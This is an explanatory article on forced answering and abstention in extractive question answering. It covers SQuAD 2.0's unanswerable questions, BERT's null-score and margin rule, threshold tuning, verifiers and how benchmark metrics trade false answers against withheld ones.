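# Forced answering and abstention on unanswerable questions in extractive question answering

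## What is an unanswerable question, and what are a reader's options?

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a model receives a question and a passage of text, and answers by copying words from the passage. The model is called a reader, and the consecutive words it copies are called a span. When the passage does not contain the answer, the reader's designers can either make it return its best span anyway, which is called forced answering, or let it return no answer, which is called abstention.

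Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, illustrated the problem with a few sentences from an article on the US Endangered Species Act. The passage names two earlier laws, the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and mentions a 1937 treaty that prohibited the hunting of right and gray whales. It therefore answers the question "What did the 1937 treaty prohibit?" but not "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The treaty presumably had a name, but the passage doesn't give it. A reader that must return something may well return "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the span that looks most like an answer, even though it is the name of a different law.

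A question is unanswerable if the given passage does not state its answer, even if the answer can be found elsewhere. The treaty question would probably be answerable from a history of whaling. It remains unanswerable from this passage even if the reader learned the treaty's name in training, because the task is to report what the text supports.

### Spans and scores

*Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), formally defines the task. Given a passage of words t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the answer must be an unbroken span tᵢ, …, tᵢ₊ₖ with 1 ≤ i ≤ i + k ≤ n. A passage of n words has n(n + 1)/2 such spans, so a 100-word passage has 5,050 candidate answers, and "no answer" is not among them. A reader built strictly to this definition can only compare spans. To abstain, it needs a "no answer" option with its own score (the null score) to compare with the best span's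 score.

The usual measures of a reader's answers are exact match and F1, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, adopted for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer that a person supplied, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If p is the share of the reader's words that also occur in the reference, and r is the share of the reference's words that the reader returned, then

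F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

Suppose the reference is "the hunting of right and gray whales" and a reader returns "right and gray whales". All four returned words occur in the reference, so p = 1. The reference has six words without the article, so r = 4/6. F1 is therefore 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, usually given as a percentage. On an unanswerable question, both measures give 1 for abstaining and 0 for returning any span.

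On the first release of SQuAD, human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to inessential words that one person included and another left out. A difference of a few points in exact match can therefore reflect where readers start and end their answers as much as how well they understand the text.

### Why SQuAD 1.1 did not require readers to check the text

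SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and nearly all of them have answers because of how the 2016 team collected them. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. Other workers later answered the development and test questions, and 2.6% of those questions were marked unanswerable by at least one worker. But the standard version, SQuAD 1.1, has no category of questions for which "no answer" is the correct response.

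The task is easier when one of the spans in the passage is guaranteed to be right, because a reader only has to find the span that fits the question better than the others do. It doesn't have to decide whether the best span is good enough to be an answer.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a shortcut in which the reader chooses a span that is of the type the question asks for and close to words from the question. The paper's example is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage names two palaces and the church, each with a pair of dates in brackets. "When" calls for a date, and the nearest one to "St. Kazimierz Church" is 1688–1692, so the shortcut gives the correct answer without using anything the passage says about building.

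They then built a simple reader, FastQA, guided by this shortcut. It scored 77.1 F1 on the SQuAD test set when the best single model on the leaderboard had 77.9. They checked some of its output by hand and found that the shortcut was enough to produce 44 of 50 correct answers and directly accounted for about 35 of 55 errors. These samples are small, and the model may not have used the shortcut even where it would have given the right answer. Those errors are better evidence that it did, because the model went wrong in the way the shortcut predicts.

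Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to each passage. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. The original answer was still in the text, but the added sentence contained a competing answer that looked related to the question, and the models often failed to distinguish the two.

The same shortcut gives the wrong law when applied to the question about the whaling treaty. The question asks for a name, and "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is a name that appears a few words from "1937 treaty".

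### The making of SQuAD 2.0

The obvious remedy was to add unanswerable questions, and researchers had already tried generating them automatically. One method paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article. Another edited an existing question by rule, for instance by replacing a name or a number. Rajpurkar and colleagues thought such questions were easy to recognize as unanswerable, and in 2018 they set two requirements for better ones. The question had to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a reader could detect it by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for, because otherwise a reader could abstain merely by noticing, for example, that the question asked "who" and the paragraph mentioned no person.

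Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. Each worker took a whole article from SQuAD 1.1 and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer, highlighting a plausible wrong answer for each. The workers saw the existing answerable questions as models, which kept the new ones similar in style. The example in their instructions changes a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization into one about how the local government defines it. The paragraph mentions local government but attributes no definition to it. To reduce noise, the team discarded questions from any worker who had written 25 or fewer on an article.

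The result was 53,775 unanswerable questions, which SQuAD 2.0 combines with the old answerable ones. The unanswerable questions make up a third of the training set and about half of the development and test sets. The team read a random 100 of them from the development set and sorted them by what makes them unanswerable.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap: a different name, number or date | The passage gives a sea-level projection from a Third Assessment Report; the question is about the fourth | 21% |
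| Antonym | An extinction let rainforests spread; the question is which extinction led to their decline | 20% |
| Mutual exclusion: the question's wording rules out what the passage offers | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers; the question is what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Negation added or removed | Pharmacies outsource risky preparations; the question is what they have never outsourced | 9% |
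| Impossible condition | Troops left a city and later returned; the question is after which battle they left for good | 4% |
| Other cases where the passage implies no answer | Researchers identified the bacterium behind the Black Death; the question is who discovered it | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | 7% |

In half of the sample, a small change of wording (a swap, an antonym or a negation) makes the question unanswerable. These questions still share most of their vocabulary with the passage, so a reader has to notice a single word to see that the answer is missing. The automatic methods produced easier examples. The best system of 2018 scored 89.6 F1 on a version of the development set with rule-edited questions and 83.0 on one with mismatched paragraphs, compared with 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0.

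The mislabelled questions, the 7% at the bottom of the table, affect every later result. A reader that finds the correct answer to one of them scores zero for it. The figure is rough because the sample has only 100 questions, and the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If it is 7%, a reader that judged every passage correctly would appear to give false answers to 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable.

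### Scores in 2018 and since

On the hidden test set, the best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried in 2018 reached 66.3 F1, and people reached 89.5. The same design trained and tested on SQuAD 1.1 had 85.8, only 5.4 points short of the human score there. For comparison, a program that always abstains gets 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. (The human figure is the majority vote of several crowdworkers, 4.8 on average, and so somewhat flatters the individual.)

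When the three systems in the study answered an unanswerable question in the development set, 49% to 55% of their answers exactly matched the span that the crowdworker had highlighted as a plausible wrong answer. So did 46% of the false answers people gave. The systems often made the mistakes a careless person would make, which makes their wrong answers hard for a user to spot.

Models closed the gap to human performance within a year. On Stanford University's official leaderboard, an ensemble (several models whose outputs are combined) built on Google's language model BERT slightly exceeded the human scores for both exact match and F1 in March 2019. The top entry, a June 2021 ensemble called IE-Net, has 90.9 exact match and 93.2 F1, compared with 86.8 and 89.5 for people.

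More recent results come from large language models, which write their answers instead of selecting a span. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested several on 10,000 of the public development questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reached 94.2 exact match after further training on SQuAD 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without that training, reached 85.2 and 86.7. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, and exact match penalizes paraphrased answers. The false-answer rate, the share of unanswerable questions that a system answers, does not depend on wording. It was 5.4% for the trained Llama, 8.5% for Claude and 11.3% for Gemini.

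Much of the remaining error now comes from the labels themselves. Sekharan and colleagues gave another language model Claude's and Gemini's false answers with the passage and question, but not the label, and it accepted more than 90% of them as complete and supported by the text. No person checked those verdicts, but the accepted answers make up 7.7% of all the unanswerable questions for Claude and 10.3% for Gemini, close to the 7% that the 2018 team found by reading. Most of these "false" answers are quite possibly defensible. If so, the trained Llama, at 5.4%, has partly learned which questions the crowdworkers tended to label unanswerable, and not only whether a passage contains an answer.

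### Two reasons to abstain

A reader has reason to abstain when the passage lacks the answer, and also when the passage has the answer but the reader would probably get it wrong. For example, FastQA was asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism. According to the passage, Taoism endured persecution from the Yuan government, but FastQA returned "Tibetan". Although the question was answerable, a user would have been better off with no answer from FastQA.

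Research on abstention has often focused on one of these reasons. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a separate model to predict when a reader will err, and had the system abstain when an error was likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, instead predicted whether the passage supplies an answer. They kept this separate from predicting errors because a model can answer wrongly even when the passage is sufficient. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorts questions into three states: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. It also argues that identifying unanswerable questions requires a different signal from telling right answers from wrong ones.

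A reader may abstain because the passage lacks the answer or because its own answer is likely to be wrong. In the first case, a better reader will not help, and the user needs another text. In the second, a better reader or a person could answer from the same text. A user who sees only "no answer" cannot tell which case applies.

The over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions that a system declines, overstates the loss from abstaining. It includes questions that the reader would have answered incorrectly anyway, so the actual loss is only the correct answers that the system withholds.

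A reader that must always answer gives a false answer to every unanswerable question. Allowing it to abstain can prevent many of these false answers, but in practice it also declines some questions that it would have answered correctly.

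## How does an extractive reader decide that a passage holds no answer?

An extractive reader scores individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses these scores to compare its best span with "no answer".

### From token scores to a best span

A simple example is Google's BERT, which joins the question and the passage into one sequence and turns each token i into a vector Tᵢ that depends on the tokens around it (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Training for question answering adds two vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The start score of token i is the dot product sᵢ = S·Tᵢ, and the end score of token j is eⱼ = E·Tⱼ. A span from i to j, with i ≤ j, scores sᵢ + eⱼ (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), and the reader returns the span with the highest total.

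In training, a function called the softmax turns the start scores into probabilities:

P(start = i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

The end scores go through the same function separately, and training raises the probabilities of the correct start and the correct end. The probability of a span is the product of its start and end probabilities. The logarithm of that product is sᵢ + eⱼ minus a constant that is the same for every span in the passage, so the sum of the scores ranks spans in the same order as the probability.

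Scoring an answer's start and end separately takes little compute but can produce odd answers. In *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering*, Fajcik, Jon and Smrz (2020) asked a BERT reader for the name of the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The passage mentions "little boy" and, a sentence later, "fat man". The reader's top answer ran from the start of the first name to the end of the second, with a probability of 33.3%, against 32.2% for "little boy" alone. Their limit of 30 tokens per answer did not exclude it.

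### Why a softmax over spans must pick one

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1. If the softmax covers only spans, one of them gets the highest probability even when none answers the question.

The probabilities also don't reflect how high the scores were. Suppose three spans in one passage score 8, 5 and 4, and three spans in another score −2, −5 and −6. Each score in the second passage is 10 lower than its counterpart in the first. Since exp(x − 10) = exp(x)·exp(−10), the common factor cancels, and the probabilities in both passages are about 94%, 5% and 2%. The 94% is the probability that the first span is the answer, assuming one of the three is.

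Using the raw scores instead does not solve the problem. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, compared a reader's span scores across several paragraphs. For the question "Who was Warsz?", one paragraph had the correct answer, a nobleman of the 12th or 13th century, but the reader gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw.

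They suggested two reasons. First, the softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so training doesn't require the reader to keep scores comparable between paragraphs. Second, a reader trained only on paragraphs with answers can rely on type-matching shortcuts like FastQA's, which lead to wrong answers when no answer is present.

### Adding a score for "no answer"

An extractive reader can avoid forced answers by scoring "no answer" against the candidate spans. Levy, Seo and colleagues needed this option in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) because they used a reader to fill in a database. They asked questions such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" of individual sentences, and many sentences about Merkel don't mention her husband.

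They took an existing reader, BiDAF, and appended a single trainable number b to its list of start scores and to its list of end scores. A sentence of N words then has N + 1 possible starts and N + 1 possible ends, and the last of each stands for "none". The probability of no answer is the product of the two "none" probabilities, and the reader abstains if this exceeds the probability of the best span. Both products have the same denominators, so the comparison simplifies. The reader answers if

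sᵢ + eⱼ > 2b.

The level of the raw scores now matters, because training has to push the best span's score above 2b when the sentence holds the answer and below 2b when it doesn't.

Levy and colleagues could also set a global cutoff, p_min, and treat a question as unanswerable if the best span's probability fell below it. A span's probability depends on the other candidate spans as well as on b, so two strong candidates in one sentence may each score higher than "no answer" but still fall below p_min because they split the probability. By varying p_min, the team could trade the number of answers against their accuracy.

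On questions about people and things that had not appeared in training, 87.7% of the reader's answers were correct, and the reader found 91.3% of the answers that existed. But the unanswerable questions were easier than those in SQuAD 2.0. Each paired a question with a sentence about a different fact, and only 14 of 40 sampled sentences contained a wrong answer of the right type.

Clark and Gardner also tried a "no answer" option, but replaced the fixed number with a score z that a small extra network computes from the question and the passage:

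P(no answer) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(sᵢ + eⱼ)).

The threshold can therefore be higher for a passage with many plausible but wrong answers and lower for one that states the answer in unusual words, which a constant b does not allow.

### BERT's null score and the margin τ

BERT gets a variable null score without an extra network. Every input begins with a special classification token, CLS, which is not a word of the question or the passage. Devlin and colleagues treated "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at this token. When a training question is unanswerable, CLS is the correct start and the correct end. If C is the vector for CLS, the null score is

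s_null = S·C + E·C.

C depends on the whole input, so s_null differs from question to question. The reader answers only if

max (sᵢ + eⱼ) > s_null + τ,

where the maximum is over spans in the passage and τ is the margin by which the best span must win. The CLS span became a common way to represent "no answer", though a later loss function drops it.

Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, pointed out that the margin, the span score minus the null score, is the logarithm of the odds between the span and "no answer". With τ = 0, the best span only has to be more probable than "no answer". With τ = 3, it has to be about 20 times as probable, since exp(3) ≈ 20, and with τ = −3, it can be up to about 20 times less probable and still be returned.

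These odds compare "no answer" with one particular span rather than with all possible answers together. Suppose that in the Hiroshima passage, which has the words "a little boy uranium gun-type bomb", the start probabilities are 0.4 for CLS and 0.3 each for "a" and "little". The end probabilities are 0.4 for CLS and 0.3 each for "boy" and "bomb". "No answer" gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and each of the four possible spans gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With τ = 0 the reader abstains, even though the four spans are versions of the same answer and total 0.36. The difference in scores is a convenient measure of confidence, but researchers have proposed several others.

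### A worked example

The table applies the rule to five questions about the passage with the whaling treaty. The scores are invented.

| Question | Best span | Span score − null score | τ = 0 | τ = 3 | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which law dates from 1929? | Migratory Bird Conservation Act | 11.0 − 5.0 = 6.0 | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? | the hunting of right and gray whales | 9.0 − 7.0 = 2.0 | Correct answer | Answer withheld | Correct answer |
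| What was the name of the 1937 treaty? (unanswerable) | Bald Eagle Protection Act | 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0 | False answer | Correct abstention | False answer |
| Which whales did the treaty protect? | right and gray whales | 5.5 − 6.5 = −1.0 | Answer withheld | Answer withheld | Correct answer |
| Who signed the treaty? (unanswerable) | Bald Eagle Protection Act | 2.0 − 6.5 = −4.5 | Correct abstention | Correct abstention | False answer |

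The reader handles three of the five questions correctly under each setting, but its mistakes differ. With τ = 0, it gives one false answer and withholds one correct answer. With the stricter margin, it gives no false answers but withholds two correct ones. When forced to answer, it withholds nothing but gives false answers to both unanswerable questions.

The rule becomes forced answering as τ goes to minus infinity. The right-hand side, s_null + τ, eventually falls below any finite span score, so the reader always answers. For these five questions, any τ below −4.5 makes the reader answer all of them.

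Lowering τ does not change which span the reader ranks highest, because it ranks spans by sᵢ + eⱼ, which includes neither s_null nor τ. Deleting the CLS option also preserves the order of spans within a passage, since it scales up all the remaining start probabilities by one common factor and all the remaining end probabilities by another. A forced answer is therefore the span that the reader had already ranked highest but did not return. Forcing cannot repair a badly chosen span, such as the one that ran from "little boy" to "fat man".

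Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, forced answers in this way from models trained on SQuAD 2.0 (v2 models). They also examined questions that these models answered correctly at first but declined to answer after a distracting sentence was added to the passage. For these questions, the second-ranked response, just behind "unanswerable", was often the correct answer, with an average F1 between 42.5 and 47.6.

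A v1 model, trained on SQuAD 1.1, answers every question, as a v2 model does under forced answering. The two may choose different spans because the v1 model learned its token scores without any unanswerable questions.

### How developers choose τ

Devlin and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest F1 on the development set, which consists of labelled questions kept apart from the training data. The reader processes every question once and stores its best span and the difference between the two scores. A short program then tries all the useful thresholds in a single pass, without running the model again.

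PaddlePaddle's *Source code for paddlenlp.metrics.squad* shows how the threshold is chosen. The program starts with the score the reader would get by abstaining on every question, which is one point for each unanswerable question. It then goes through the questions from the largest difference to the smallest, updating the score as if the reader had answered each one. An answerable question adds the F1 of its answer, and an unanswerable one subtracts the point already counted for it. The program keeps the threshold that gave the highest running total.

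The table already lists the five questions in the right order. The total starts at 2, and after each successive question it is 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3. It first reaches its maximum of 4 after the second question, so the program would have the reader answer when the difference is at least 2. The total is also 4 after the fourth question, where the reader gives three correct answers and one false one. The program picks the stricter threshold only because it came first, since F1 alone does not distinguish a reader that withholds one answer from a reader that gives one false answer.

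The chosen margin τ also depends on the share of development questions that are unanswerable. If nearly all of a system's real questions had answers, the same reader would do better with a lower τ than the one tuned on SQuAD 2.0, because there would be fewer false answers to prevent.

(PaddlePaddle's threshold has the opposite sign to τ. The program subtracts the span score from the null score and abstains if the result is above the threshold, so a higher threshold there means more answers.)

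### Long documents

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a longer document must be split into overlapping windows. Fajcik and colleagues used inputs of up to 384 tokens, including the question, with an overlap setting of 128. The reader scores each window separately, which brings back the problem of comparing scores between passages.

The baseline reader in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), a competition on how well readers cope with unfamiliar datasets, had no null score. At test time it returned the highest-scoring span from any window, so it was forced to answer even if the whole document held no answer. Its developers trained it only on windows that contained the answer, and Clark and Gardner had found that this kind of training produces overconfident scores.

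A reader that uses a null score computes one for every window. The usual rule, which both PaddlePaddle and Fajcik and colleagues follow, compares the lowest of these null scores with the score of the best span from any window. The minimum makes sense because most windows of a long document will lack the answer even when the document contains it, so the document should count as unanswerable only if every window appears to lack the answer.

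The drawback is that the two scores may come from different windows. Suppose one window has a best span score of 7 and a null score of 6, and another has 4 and 1. The rule subtracts 1 from 7 to get 6, although the differences within the windows are only 1 and 3. The combined difference is never smaller than the largest difference within a window, so splitting a document tends to favour answering. Tuning τ on documents of similar length can offset some of this bias.

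Alberti and colleagues avoided the mismatch by subtracting each window's null score from the scores of its spans before comparing windows. In the example, their method would choose the span from the second window, with a difference of 3, over the higher-scoring span from the first. The null score therefore affects which span the reader chooses as well as whether it answers. To force an answer without changing the choice of span, a developer would have to lower τ and keep subtracting the null score.

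Long documents also unbalance the training data. Alberti and colleagues used Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google queries with whole Wikipedia pages. Each page produced 30 windows on average, and about 98% of all windows contained no answer. The team kept roughly one in fifty of the windows without answers, so that the training data had about as many windows with answers as without.

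### Verifiers

Before and alongside BERT's rule, several teams added a second component to check the reader's decision. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, argued that a null score alone does not test whether the chosen span is a legitimate answer. Their reader proposes a span for every question, so they trained it on correct answers and on the plausible wrong answers that crowdworkers had marked in SQuAD 2.0. A verifier then takes the question, the span and the sentence containing the span, and estimates the probability that there is no answer. The system averages this with the reader's estimate and abstains when the average exceeds a threshold tuned for F1.

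The verifier raised F1 on the development set from 69.1 to 71.5. When the reader used ELMo, an earlier kind of pretrained word representation, the gain was smaller, from 73.7 to 74.8.

This verifier helped mostly by letting through correct answers that would otherwise have been withheld, rather than by catching false ones. In the model without ELMo, the share of all questions that were answerable but declined fell from 17% to 11.3%, while the share that were unanswerable but answered rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.8%. A looser threshold would move both figures in the same directions, but it would not explain the higher F1, because the threshold was already tuned for F1 with and without the verifier.

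*Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) describes Retro-Reader, a system that uses two models side by side. One only classifies the question as answerable or unanswerable, while the other finds spans and computes a null score as BERT does. Retro-Reader weights the two models' answerability scores equally and compares the result with a threshold. The classifier never sees the proposed span, so it provides a second judgment of answerability but does not check the answer itself.

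One of their examples asks for the second and third most populated megalopolises after Southern California. The passage ranks Southern California third, behind the Great Lakes and Northeastern megalopolises, so it names none that come after. The ordinary reader returned those two anyway, and Retro-Reader abstained. Its no-answer score was 1.73 against 0.03 for the span, with a threshold of −0.98. (The paper's text prints the rule with the inequality reversed. The example only works if a high no-answer score leads to abstention.)

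Retro-Reader raised development F1 from 90.2 to 90.9 with the language model ALBERT and from 90.6 to 91.3 with ELECTRA, another language model. Part of the gain came from having two models, because an ensemble of two ordinary ALBERT readers reached 90.6. The improvements are smaller than those of Hu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the verifiers differ in design, but it suggests that a separate check adds less as the underlying reader improves.

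### Generative models

A generative model, such as a large language model, writes its reply one token at a time and has no start scores, end scores or CLS span to compare, so it has to express "no answer" as text. The developer chooses a reply, for instance the word "unanswerable", and uses instructions or training examples to get the model to give it.

Without a prescribed reply, a model can word an abstention in many ways. In *UNK-VQA*, a dataset of questions about images, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) offered human annotators three responses to an unanswerable question: "I cannot answer", "I don't know" and "Not sure". A model's abstentions can vary at least as much, and an evaluation has to recognise all of them.

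If the wording of the no-answer reply is fixed, a developer can still apply a margin by calculating the probability of that reply and having the system abstain only when it is high enough. With free wording, that probability is spread over many phrases, so there is no single null score to adjust. Forced answering is also less exact, because the output may still be a refusal in other words even if the developer instructs the model always to answer or blocks the prescribed phrase.

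## How do benchmark scores count answers and abstentions?

SQuAD 2.0 scores each question from 0 to 1 and averages the scores over the dataset. Each question's score depends on whether the question has an answer and whether the reader gives one.

| | Reader answers | Reader abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | F1 of the answer, from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | 0 | 1 |

Exact match follows the same rule, except that an answer to an answerable question earns either 0 or 1. In the official evaluation program, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, an abstention is an empty string. The reference answer to an unanswerable question is an empty string too, so the program simply checks whether the two agree. (Because it strips articles and punctuation first, a reader that returned only the word "the" would also get the point.)

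A completely wrong answer to an answerable question scores 0, the same as an abstention. On an unanswerable question, answering instead of abstaining loses a full point, which is as much as a perfect answer earns on an answerable question.

### The score for always abstaining

A program that abstains on every question gets one point for each unanswerable question and nothing for the rest, so its score equals the percentage of questions that are unanswerable. In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, which gives the baseline of 48.9 F1 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported. On the development set, where 5,945 of the 11,873 questions are unanswerable, it would score 50.1.

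Scores on SQuAD 2.0 therefore make systems look better than they are. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 F1, only 17.4 points more than a program that abstains on every question. A system that always answers can score at most 51.1 on the test set. If its spans average 90 F1 on the answerable questions, it scores about 46 overall, below the 48.9 from always abstaining.

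The always-abstain baseline is higher for some other datasets. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examined two datasets whose questions come from people who did not already know the answer. In the training data, 50.1% of the questions in Natural Questions and 59.9% of those in TyDi QA, which covers 11 languages, were unanswerable. Under the SQuAD 2.0 rule, always abstaining on the TyDi QA questions would score about 60.

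Natural Questions avoids this by combining precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the available answers that it finds. A system that never answers has a recall of zero. A wrong span lowers precision even when the document contains the answer, so giving a doubtful answer is risky. The SQuAD 2.0 rule has no equivalent penalty in that case.

### Why forcing cannot lose when every question has an answer

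When every question in a test is answerable, as in SQuAD 1.1, forcing a model to answer cannot lower its total F1 score. Its scores stay the same on questions it would have answered anyway. On questions where it would have abstained, it receives the F1 of its best span, which cannot be negative, instead of 0. The total rises if any of these spans shares a word with the reference answer, and otherwise stays the same.

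This is true of any reader, even one whose spans are poor and whose low confidence in them is justified. A higher score after forcing is therefore not evidence that the low confidence was mistaken. Tran and colleagues made the related point that v2 models are at a disadvantage to v1 models on answerable questions, because they can respond "unanswerable" when that is never correct. The v2 models' scores rose once the team removed that option.

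The guarantee only applies when comparing the same model with and without forcing, so a forced v2 model may still score below a v1 model that chooses different spans. It also requires that forcing not change which span the model chooses. Lowering τ meets this requirement.

When a test contains unanswerable questions, forcing a model to answer every question loses one point for each correct abstention it would have made. Forcing raises the overall score only if the answers the model would otherwise have withheld earn more total F1 than the points lost.

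### When answering pays

The same comparison works for a single question. Let q be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and let f be the F1 that the reader's best span can expect if the question is answerable. Abstaining earns q points on average, and answering earns (1 − q)f. Answering therefore pays when

(1 − q)f > q,

which is the same as q < f/(1 + f). A reader that is certain of its span (f = 1) should answer as long as the question is more likely answerable than not. With f = 0.5 it should answer only if q is below a third, and with f = 0.2 only if q is below a sixth.

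Suppose a passage lists many names and almost certainly includes the one the question asks for, so q = 0.02, but the reader has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the right name if it is there. Answering earns 0.098 points on average and abstaining earns 0.02, so the reader should answer, even though it will be wrong about nine times in ten. At q = 0, answering is better than abstaining if the reader has any chance of giving a partly correct answer.

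Doubt about the span lowers the value of q at which the reader should abstain, but it is a reason to abstain only when combined with doubt about the passage. When FastQA answered "Tibetan" to the question about the religion that the Yuan dynasty discouraged, its wrong answer scored the same as abstaining would have. A developer who wants a reader to withhold such answers needs a different score, such as one that subtracts points for errors.

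The inequality also explains why τ = 0 is a sensible starting point for the BERT rule of Devlin and colleagues. Under exact match, (1 − q)f is the probability that the best span is the correct answer, and q is the probability of "no answer". Answering gives the higher expected score when the span is more probable than "no answer", which is the condition for answering at τ = 0. Under F1, a partly correct span can also earn credit, so the best τ is slightly below zero. Both results assume that the reader's probabilities are accurate on the test questions. They often aren't, so developers tune τ on labelled data instead.

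### HasAns and NoAns scores

The official program also reports the average score on answerable questions alone (HasAns) and on unanswerable questions alone (NoAns). If u is the share of unanswerable questions, then

overall F1 = (1 − u) × HasAns + u × NoAns.

A reader earns a point on an unanswerable question only by abstaining, so

NoAns = 1 − false-answer rate.

On answerable questions, abstentions score 0 and answers score their F1, so

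HasAns = (1 − over-abstention rate) × F1 of the answers given,

where the last factor is the average over the answerable questions that the reader answers. A HasAns score of 72 could come from a reader that answers everything with an average F1 of 72, or from one that answers 80% of the questions with an average of 90. The two readers need different improvements, and HasAns alone does not distinguish them.

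Overall F1 hides even more. The table shows two invented systems on 100 questions, half of them unanswerable.

| | Eager system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Average F1 of those answers | 90 | 90 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 30 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Points | 45 + 30 = 75 | 27 + 48 = 75 |
| **Overall F1** | **75** | **75** |
| HasAns | 90 | 54 |
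| NoAns | 60 | 96 |
| False-answer rate | 40% | 4% |
| Over-abstention rate | 0% | 40% |

The eager and cautious systems would tie on a leaderboard sorted by F1. The eager system gives 70 answers, 20 of them (29%) to questions that the passage does not answer. The cautious system gives 32 answers, 2 of them (6%) false, but leaves 20 answerable questions unanswered.

Sekharan and colleagues report a milder case with real models. On 10,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.45 points of exact match. It matched a reference answer on 283 more answerable questions but gave 138 more false answers, for a net gain of 145 questions. The two models declined almost the same share of answerable questions, 3.4% for Gemini and 3.3% for Claude, so Gemini's advantage came from matching the reference more often when it answered, not from answering more of them. Some of that advantage came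 from wording. When another language model gave credit to unmatched answers that were similar in meaning to the references, Claude moved ahead, with 92.8 to Gemini's 91.7.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) recommends reporting false-answer and over-abstention rates alongside F1, because some models with similar F1 scores had false-answer rates that differed more than twofold.

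If a developer supplies the reader's no-answer probabilities, the program also reports a "best F1". It tries every threshold on the questions it is scoring and reports the highest F1 it finds. This figure can't be lower than the F1 at a threshold chosen in advance, and it tends to overstate how well the reader would do on new questions.

### How tuning τ ties a reader to the benchmark

A margin tuned for F1 on the development set suits that set's share of unanswerable questions. Even within SQuAD 2.0, that share is a third in the training data and a half in the development set. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a tuned threshold did slightly better than always taking the most probable response, and they suggested the difference in shares as a possible reason.

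Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far the margin should move. Suppose that a reader's probabilities are accurate when the share of unanswerable questions is u, and that the share then changes to u′ while the questions of each kind stay similar. The odds of "no answer" against any span are multiplied by the same factor as the overall odds of an unanswerable question. Since τ works on the logarithm of those odds, the best margin changes by

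ln[u′/(1 − u′)] − ln[u/(1 − u)].

About a third of the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 training set are unanswerable, compared with about half in the development set. The odds that a question is unanswerable therefore roughly double, so the margin should rise by ln 2, or about 0.7.

An early reader provides a check on this reasoning. Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, used a classifier to estimate whether a question was answerable, and they noted that the default cutoff of 0.5 suited the training data but not the test data. They raised it to 0.7, which made the reader abstain more often. (The paper calls the classifier's output the probability that a question is unanswerable, but its training formula and results only make sense if the output is the probability that the question is answerable.)

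In theory, the best cutoff is almost the same. U-Net's spans averaged about 0.85 F1 on answerable questions, so answering raises the expected score when the probability that a question is answerable exceeds 1/(1 + 0.85), or 54% (odds of 1.18 to 1). The ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions was twice as high in the classifier's training data as in the evaluation data, so the cutoff for its estimate should be odds of 2.36 to 1, or a probability of 0.70. The close match is probably partly luck, since the classifier's probabilities may not have been accurate and the higher cutoff improved overall F1 only slightly.

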